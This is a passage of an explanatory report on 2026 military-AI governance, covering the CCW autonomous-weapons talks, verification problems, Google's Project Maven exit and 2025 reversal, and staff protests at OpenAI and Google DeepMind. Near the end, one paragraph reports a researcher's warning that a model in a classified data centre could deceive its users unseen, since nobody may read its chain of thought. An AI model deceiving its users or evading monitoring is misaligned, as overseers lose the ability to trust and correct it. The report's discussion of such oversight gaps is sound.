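Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the international treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters of a treaty midway through the week. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating, which is a looser standard because a state that is open to negotiating may not push for it.

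*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his reporting relies on informal conversations, but his account of the wording is detailed.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
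| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", with further rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with the "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
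| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have meant continuing much as before.

The change from a protocol to an instrument probably matters more than the change of verb from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which attracted the most attention. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the treaty was finished. Diplomats can elaborate a binding text if their governments have agreed that it will be binding. In Geneva, the states that wanted a treaty had already given up a commitment to a binding text before "negotiate" was dropped.

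The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is done. Any state could block the content or, later, the legal form. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said the group would identify which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If he is right, the substance of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" could return, though the mandate does not require it.

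Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the UN talks a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There has been some progress since 2023, when the experts were asked only for elements of an instrument, but the result falls far short of the binding treaty that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted by 2026.

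### What the United States, Russia and China want

The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. This is consistent with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets conditions for autonomous weapons but bans none of them. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said that talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

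According to Løvold, only Russia insisted on the final changes early on Saturday. American diplomats had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, and the majority gave up the binding protocol to win over both countries. Because Russia's objection was enough to block negotiations, it is impossible to know whether the United States would have blocked them alone.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn by itself to do things people did not expect. China has usually presented the list to mean that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable.

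Hardly any weapon meets China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. A drone that finds and shoots soldiers without human approval would be acceptable if its operators could call it off, or if its software did not change after launch. Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so a ban based on this definition would add very little to existing law. China has also said it would support a binding agreement when "conditions are ripe", which lets it sound favourable to a treaty without committing to a date.

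China was not one of the seven sponsors of the November proposal to negotiate, but Løvold, Jurist and ABC News do not report that it objected. China joined the consensus on the final wording, but so did the United States, Russia and all seven sponsors, so this is weak evidence of what it would have preferred. Because Russia objected in public, China did not have to show whether it would have accepted a real negotiation.

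### General Assembly votes and the summit in Spain

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more about where states stand. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which arranged consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and 15 states abstained. A year later a similar resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. This time the United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against, as did Russia and Israel, while China abstained.

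In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9. The United States and Russia opposed it. Biden had affirmed the principle of human control a year earlier, and the American vote did not reject that principle. But it suggests that Washington is more willing to endorse the principle in its own words than to let other countries turn it into a rule.

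Governments have also met outside the UN at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The summits cover all military AI, including decision-support systems, which the CCW talks largely leave aside. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a somewhat more detailed "blueprint".

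At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It has no legal force, so the signatories gave up very little. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over such limits.

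### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory checked what came out. They could do this because a missile's range depends on features such as its size and number of stages, which are difficult to change in secret. A drone has no such outward sign of autonomy, because changing one software setting can be enough to let it attack without an operator's approval.

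Suppose that 5 per cent of the drones in a very large fleet carried forbidden software. Inspectors who examined 59 drones chosen at random would catch the violation about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 59 would be clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The same calculation works for missiles, but a clean result for missiles stays useful for months because building new ones takes time, whereas a technician could load the forbidden software onto drones the day after the inspectors left.

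Reading the code would not solve this. The part that recognises targets is usually a neural network, made up of millions or billions of numbers, and even its developers can only partly predict its behaviour by inspecting them. Sharing those numbers could also help an enemy fool the drone. A state could show inspectors an approved version and use a different one in war.

Human control is also harder to check than the number of missiles because it is something people do during an attack, not a feature of the drone.

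### Checking conduct instead of code

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks afterwards. Each state would keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. It would run the record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and give only the string to an international body. The string does not reveal the record's contents, but even a tiny change to the record would produce a different string. If another country later accused the state of an illegal attack, investigators could ask for the record and use the string to check that nobody had altered it.

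Time stamps in such a record could also show that an operator had approved 40 targets in a minute. But the method cannot show whether the state falsified the record when making it, and a state that wanted to hide an attack might file nothing. Investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage, to know that a record was missing. Armed forces would also have to hand over secret footage, perhaps during a war.

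Sealed hardware might help prevent violations. Engineers could build a drone whose weapon fires only after a separate chip receives a signed command from a human operator, and inspectors could check the seals on these chips. But a state could replace the chips once a war began, and jamming the radio link would stop the drones from firing.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement on the behaviour of autonomous systems, modelled on the agreement that American and Soviet admirals used from 1972 to avoid collisions at sea. Navies could agree, for example, that uncrewed ships will keep a certain distance from other vessels and signal when they are operating autonomously. Each side can see whether the other follows such rules without examining any software. The rules would fit naturally in the military crisis memorandum that Washington and Beijing have promised. They could prevent an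 accident near Taiwan, but because they are meant for peacetime, they would not restrict autonomous attacks once a war had started.

### Options outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules on AI weapons will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Willing governments could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. The Assembly did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

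The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a more encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and a few days later the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. A major power can therefore later join a treaty that was adopted over objections, but this one required China to control its exports, which is a smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

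A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, China and Russia would still bind many of their customers and some of their allies, but it would do much less about the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. To address that, the two governments could write down the understanding that Bessent described, and state which operations count as major and what a person must know before approving one. Neither would have to open its software to the other, and each could cite the text if the other seemed to be breaking it. They could do this without waiting for the CCW, but the agreement would not bind Russia, which is already using drones with autonomous targeting in Ukraine.

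## Project Maven and Google's ban on weapons work

Governments have agreed on few limits to military AI, and some of the people who build it have tried to make their employers set limits instead. Their best-known success came in 2018, when protests by Google staff led the company to leave Project Maven and adopt a ban on AI for weapons that lasted less than seven years.

### What Google supplied

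In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted Maven's software to label objects in as many as 38 categories. Google joined that September. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed the company's role. Google told them it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its free software for building machine-learning programs. It said the tools flagged images for people to review, worked on unclassified data and were for "non-offensive uses only".

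The Pentagon could have downloaded TensorFlow without Google's help, but Google was also doing custom work. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline of the project. A Google team visited an air base to meet the analysts who would use the software, and engineers kept working with the military to improve the software, including its user interface.

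Google kept its part quiet. The contract ran through another firm, ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without mutual consent. In an email that September, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned that the subject was "red meat to the media".

### The letter and the resignations

Many employees learned of the project in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, and the news spread through internal mailing lists. Employees then wrote a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter also warned that Maven would harm Google's "ability to compete for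 talent", a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. By May nearly 4,000 people had signed the letter, about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The signatories rejected the argument that Google could take part because Microsoft and Amazon were doing so. According to Common Dreams (2018), they thought Google was different because of its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its reach into the lives of billions of users.

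Some employees supported the project, and Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, hosted debates with speakers on both sides. In April she told staff that Google would write ethical principles and take on no similar work until it had them. She also said she was sorry that the company had signed the contract before writing them, according to Fortune (2018).

About a dozen people resigned that spring. Some told Gizmodo (2018) that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work. Others opposed any military work, or felt that executives had stopped listening to staff. Some also had complaints unrelated to Maven, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference.

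### What Laura Nolan warned of

Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin, left later in 2018 after nine years at Google. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that she had learned of Maven from a colleague in late 2017. Her team would have to help build data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. Google's statement about unclassified data may still have been accurate for the pilot, but the company was evidently preparing for classified work beyond it.

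Nolan feared the surveillance as well as the killing it might lead to. She said the system would follow everyone in an area almost in real time, and that its designers talked of letting an analyst click on a house to see who had visited. The internal timeline describes only limited tracking of certain kinds of objects at first, so she was partly describing where the work was heading. She compared living under such surveillance to living in a part of Pakistan where, according to a 2012 report, people had been afraid to attend funerals or send their children to school when drones were overhead.

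After leaving, Nolan joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and briefed diplomats at the UN. In 2019 she called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which she said could start a war by accident or cause mass atrocities, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google worker calls for strict regulations to stop ‘killer robots’*. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since it gave information to people. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, Nolan makes the technical argument that all software has bugs and testing cannot find them all. This does not rule out autonomous weapons by itself, since airliners also depend on software with undiscovered faults. But an airliner has pilots who can take over, and nobody is normally trying to confuse its computers.

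### What Google gave up

In early June 2018, about two weeks after news of the resignations, Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash. Google did not cancel the existing contract, although the letter had demanded it.

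Days later, Pichai published AI principles for the company. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

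This was much less than the staff had asked for. The principles might not have excluded Maven, because Google could have argued that software that labels objects for an analyst does not "directly" facilitate injury. For Nolan, the surveillance clause was the last straw. She argued that no treaty or common rule limits spying, so powerful countries set the norms to suit themselves. This is slightly overstated, since a UN treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but governments disagree about what it requires of spies abroad.

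In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

### Why the protest had force

Google depended on people whom it could not easily replace. Its motto, "Don't Be Evil", had been a major advantage in recruiting engineers in one of the tightest labour markets in history, according to Boing Boing's *Deep look at the Googler Uprising, drawing on insider interviews* (2019), which summarises a Wired investigation. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google as an employer. In June 2018 Bloomberg reported that management had postponed an isolated system that Google needed for sensitive government work after nine engineers refused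 to build it.

The staff could also organise quickly. Google had long encouraged employees to challenge its decisions, and they could reach thousands of colleagues through internal mailing lists. Nolan told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company later closed many of those lists and its internal social network (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

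Giving up Maven cost Google little at first. Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, while an internal email put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion, so even the larger sum was little more than an hour's revenue. The sales team expected Maven spending to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was only about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

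Giving up JEDI looked like a bigger sacrifice. Nolan thought it was the contract executives really wanted, and the emails describe Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing. But Google was missing certifications and most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google was giving up only a chance at the money. The Pentagon also did not threaten Google the way it later threatened Anthropic.

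Bad publicity probably mattered too. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, the day before Greene announced that Google would leave Maven.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon had added $100 million to Maven's budget a month after Google's role became public, and it continued the programme with other suppliers. Amazon was already running some of the computing. Palantir became the main supplier and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract to almost $1.3 billion. By 2026 American forces were using Maven to select targets in the war with Iran.

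The protest therefore changed who built Maven but did not stop it. It may have slowed the programme, though no public evidence shows by how much. Google did not stay away from the Pentagon for long. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the cloud contract that replaced JEDI, worth up to $9 billion in total.

### The charge of helping China

Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, said in 2018 that Google was overlooking the people its software might save. He argued that analysing drone footage could lead to a strike but could also prevent an attack on hundreds of soldiers or civilians. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, which was competing for the JEDI contract, said that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon.

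The most damaging criticism was that Google seemed willing to help China's authoritarian government while refusing to help the US government. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, and in 2018 it was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google's leaders considered Dragonfly so sensitive that they often discussed it only in person and took no notes.

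In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then said the benefit was really more direct. Two days later President Trump wrote that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S." That July the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, Google's rival for military work, called Google's choices "seemingly treasonous" and urged the FBI and CIA to investigate.

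Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruitment and healthcare. Pichai met Trump in late March, and Trump said afterwards that Pichai was committed to the American military. In July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and found no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Google had also ended Dragonfly, which its staff had protested.

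Nobody has published evidence that Google worked for the PLA. Dunford's point was broader. Under military-civil fusion, the PLA can draw on civilian research and on engineers who trained at a foreign company. That is a reasonable worry about having a laboratory in Beijing, but it would have applied equally if Google had stayed in Maven. Refusing the Pentagon could have helped China only by leaving American forces with worse software, and other companies soon took over the work.

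Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who supported the protest, asked whether a company with users all over the world should strengthen one country's military. Most of those users live outside the United States, and Maven's surveillance was aimed at people abroad.

### The 2025 reversal

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, did not mention the removal. In it, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead".

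| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ruled out if their main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Ruled out if it violated internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Ruled out technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles | Work should stay consistent with widely accepted principles |
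| Benefits and risks | Google would weigh them, in addition to the bans | Google weighs them case by case |

Hassabis gave his reasons in two interviews. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said capable models were now so widely available that anyone could use them for anything. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that he still thought there should be no lethal autonomous weapons but that some countries were building them.

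A more dangerous world is a serious reason for a company to help its country's armed forces. But Google did not have to drop its ban on weapons to do the work Hassabis said it was best suited to, defending against cyber and biological attacks. The 2018 principles expressly allowed cybersecurity work with the military and did not prohibit biosecurity. The spread of capable models is also a weak reason to drop the ban. It means Google's refusal would deny the Pentagon less, but it also reduces the Pentagon's need for Google. Hassabis conceded that open models were not quite as good as the best proprietary ones.

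He also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required benefits to substantially outweigh risks. The 2018 text included that test but listed the banned applications separately, so passing it could not justify building a weapon. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the new language vague in a letter to Google released by his office.

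The deeper objection is that a promise to weigh each case does not bind the company. A company makes a commitment in advance because a customer, competitor or president may later press it to change its mind. If it promises only to use its judgement, that pressure can affect the judgement. Google also judges each case itself and earns money if it approves the work. On a classified network, it may not know what the uses are.

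Hassabis told Axios that Google had the right committees and senior people to make such decisions. Judging each case allows a company to treat a weapon for a country under invasion differently from one for the invader, which a ban does not. The 2018 ban was also not very secure, because Google had made it alone and could delete it at any time.

### DeepMind's promise of 2014

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Hassabis co-founded, seemed to have a firmer guarantee. When Google bought it in 2014, the company promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and Perrigo describes the promise as part of a signed contract. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. According to the Oxford Martin School, Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, said that Google's offer was not the best financially and that the board was part of the reason DeepMind accepted it. Tallinn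 added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or let it lapse as the company reorganised. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, partly because they feared the company was violating its own rules, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*.

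By April 2025 Google was selling the American and Israeli armed forces services that included DeepMind's AI. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the promise in order to pursue human-level AI, and Hassabis said he had not. A year later Google accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms.

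## The 2026 resignations and letters at OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI and Google accepted versions of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms in 2026, some of their staff protested with letters, a court brief and resignations. OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause in its contract. Google is not known to have changed its contract, though it later relaxed a rule against former employees criticising the company.

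### Caitlin Kalinowski leaves OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski worked on robots and other hardware at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) gives her position as "member of technical staff" and describes her as a senior member of the robotics team, which she had helped to build. Some reports less carefully call her the company's head of robotics. There is no public sign that she took part in the talks with the Pentagon or saw the full contract.

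She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining its limits. She called surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also praised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said she was proud of what the team had built.

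OpenAI amended its contract on 2 March, and she announced her resignation on 7 March, although she may have decided earlier. The amendment's new limits on surveillance addressed part of her concern, but it left the weapons clause unchanged. She had also complained about haste, which no amendment could undo.

OpenAI told NPR that the agreement made its limits clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". This statement is firmer on weapons than the clause OpenAI published. Kalinowski resigned and said she would take a little time off before returning to work on "responsible physical AI".

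OpenAI changed its contract under pressure that came in the days before her exit and included customers boycotting ChatGPT and complaints from staff, Nolan reports. Google's deal, two months later, attracted much less public attention.

### The letters and the court brief

Between late February and the end of April, staff at the two companies made four joint appeals.

| Appeal | Date | Who signed | What they wanted |
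|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter to the leaders of both companies | Late February | Nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google, at an early count | Both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands together |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | Late February | More than 100 Google AI staff according to the *New York Times*, about 250 according to its organiser | No deal allowing surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight |
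| Court brief supporting Anthropic | 9 March | More than 30 people from both companies, including Dean | A halt to the Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | 27 April | More than 600 Google staff, later perhaps 1,000 | No classified military work |

The open letter's signatories hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. They were trying to get their employers out of the suppliers' prisoner's dilemma. Showing each company that the other's staff also wanted to refuse might have made refusal look safer. But employees cannot commit their employers to anything, and OpenAI announced its deal while people were still signing.

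The court brief was an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer a court their arguments, and the signatories acted as private individuals. They worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they had no obvious commercial reason to argue that its worries about weapons and surveillance were legitimate. Judge Lin blocked the penalties later that month, but she might well have done so without the brief. According to the *New York Times*, the brief made some Pentagon officials more wary of relying on Google because it reminded them that the company had left Project Maven after a staff protest.

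### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by former DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, gives the most detailed account of the protest at Google. Turner's campaign grew out of an earlier effort to stop Google selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He took no part in the talks with the Pentagon, so what he knows first-hand is mainly how managers dealt with staff who objected. Press reports confirm the petition and the court brief, but nobody outside the company can check his account of private conversations.

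Turner doubted that Pichai would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but thought he might care about losing one or two people who were very hard to replace. Turner also distrusted large coalitions, because Google could break one up by offering its senior members big bonuses to stay. He therefore focused on Dean, Google's thirtieth employee, who had helped lead work on Gemini. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Firstpost reported that on 25 February, during the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, Dean wrote publicly that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", which protects against unreasonable searches.

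The next day Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues marked it with a heart, and he privately invited them to sign a petition to Dean. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* quotes the petitioners asking Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed their limits. Turner says he collected about 250 signatures within a day or two, so the newspaper's lower count may be an earlier one.

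Like Anthropic, the petitioners asked for limits only on surveillance of Americans. Turner later regretted this because it offered nothing to people in other countries and made a concession before any bargaining began.

In March an organiser of the court brief encouraged Turner to approach Dean, who agreed to sign. By Turner's count, 18 of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind, and he had brought in eight of them. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

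### The 25-page proposal

If Dean did confront Pichai, Turner wanted him to have something specific to ask for, since a vague demand might produce a contract that only looked better. Using vacation days, he wrote 25 pages of contract terms and rules for a body that would review future deals. Its main provisions were:

- Contracts would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and AI profiling of people in general, but would allow uses such as missile defence.
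- Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud, which sells to the military, would have two seats, and nobody could review a deal they had worked on.
- The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
- If management overruled the body, a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would disclose it.
- Google could not dissolve the body without giving notice and disclosing any breaches that it had found and the company had not fixed.

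He also included some less important provisions for Google to bargain away, such as a right to take disputes to Alphabet's board. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on his drafts, and he says they thought well of the result.

Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline for the new terms was 8 July and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him a decision, and Google signed in late April.

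The delay does not prove that anyone suppressed the proposal. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. A large company also would not normally let a research scientist redraft a contract that others were negotiating. But managers had known about the Pentagon's demand since January, so they had time to consider limits.

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected these terms. It had just punished Anthropic for insisting on narrower ones. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier.

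Even if Google had approved it, the review body would have been fairly weak. It could have advised and delayed, but the main consequence of ignoring it would have been that AI staff found out, and Google had already shown that it could withstand their disapproval. The chief scientist would also have had to choose its members, and Dean left the company in August. The proposal's strongest feature was that it would have made it harder for Google to abandon promises quietly, as it had abandoned its 2018 ban.

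### The letter to Pichai and Google's answer

On 27 April, with the deal close, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and that more than 20 were directors or vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes a passage in which they wrote that, "as people working on AI", they knew such systems can concentrate power and make mistakes.

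The signatories asked Google to refuse all classified work. Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so they reasoned that refusal was the only dependable way to prevent misuse. Such a ban would have excluded harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* notes that they proposed no other framework for defence work. Turner would have drawn the line elsewhere, but he signed because he thought this line was better than none.

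Turner learned of the signed deal at 11:45 that night from a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He says Google never announced it internally. He felt unable to do any more work for the company and left on 9 June without another job. He has also said he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, responded to Google's staff in a memo. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Nolan adds that Google told staff it "proudly" works with the armed forces, and that one DeepMind researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

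Walker's argument is worth considering as a case for working with the Pentagon at all, but it does not explain why Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI. Google has not publicly explained the difference. An elected government decides how to use its armed forces, and it's not obvious why several hundred engineers should be able to deny it a tool that other companies already supply. If democracies are going to use AI in war, it may also be better for them to use good AI.

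Managers reassured staff in two ways. The main one was to tell them to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter to Pichai, told Bloomberg, according to The Next Web. The other was to say that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to Gemini without receiving a copy of the model. With an ordinary customer, the supplier can inspect those requests. Turner guessed that Google would instead install servers inside a military data centre with no link back to the company. The Pentagon would then have only API access, as managers had said, but Google would be unable to inspect its requests. Turner did not know how Google would set up the system, but his guess is consistent with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see military prompts.

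Turner also warned that a model in a classified data centre might deceive its users without being caught, whatever officers asked it to do. One of the best ways to detect such deception is to read the model's chain of thought, the running notes it produces as it works through a problem. He argued that in a classified data centre, nobody trained to do this may be reading those notes. He hoped the Pentagon would fix the problem by training its own staff.

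### Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android operating system, announced in June that he was leaving. He said that management had "lost its moral compass" and that leaving had become "unavoidable" (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). He was more senior than most of those who resigned publicly. His job gave him expertise in software security, but there is no sign that he had seen the contract.

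Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, criticised Google's governance in an essay while he still worked there, then resigned in early October. He objected more to how Google supervised military uses than to the uses themselves. He told the BBC that the company's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). He added that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses and little visibility into them. The reported contract supports his claim about the veto. He also doubted that the same oversight would be enough to develop superintelligence safely.

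Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles. It also said that employees have safe channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. The statement did not address Kirsch's point that a company can't supervise what it can't see.

Liguori, who resigned on 20 October, opposed military work more broadly, objecting to Google's work for Israel as well as the Pentagon deal. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. She had not witnessed military uses of AI, but she had experienced how difficult it was to discuss them. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its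 Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government, at a team meeting. Liguori also said that Google deleted articles she had posted in internal channels if they contained the word "genocide".

Liguori's contract banned her from criticising Google for life, and she broke that clause by speaking to reporters. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of DeepMind staff in London discussed the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. British law already prevents employers from using such clauses to stop people reporting crimes or dangers to health and safety, but it gives much less protection to someone who thinks a lawful military contract is wrong.

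Google made its clearest concession of the year in the dispute over the clause. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving, Breese reports. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that new employees would no longer face the restriction but existing contracts would not change. Former staff therefore have to rely on the company's promise, and current staff still risk their careers if they speak publicly.

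### The drone-swarm contest

In 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software for directing drone swarms by voice. Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. This suggests that Google still had limits on what it would build after dropping the 2018 ban.

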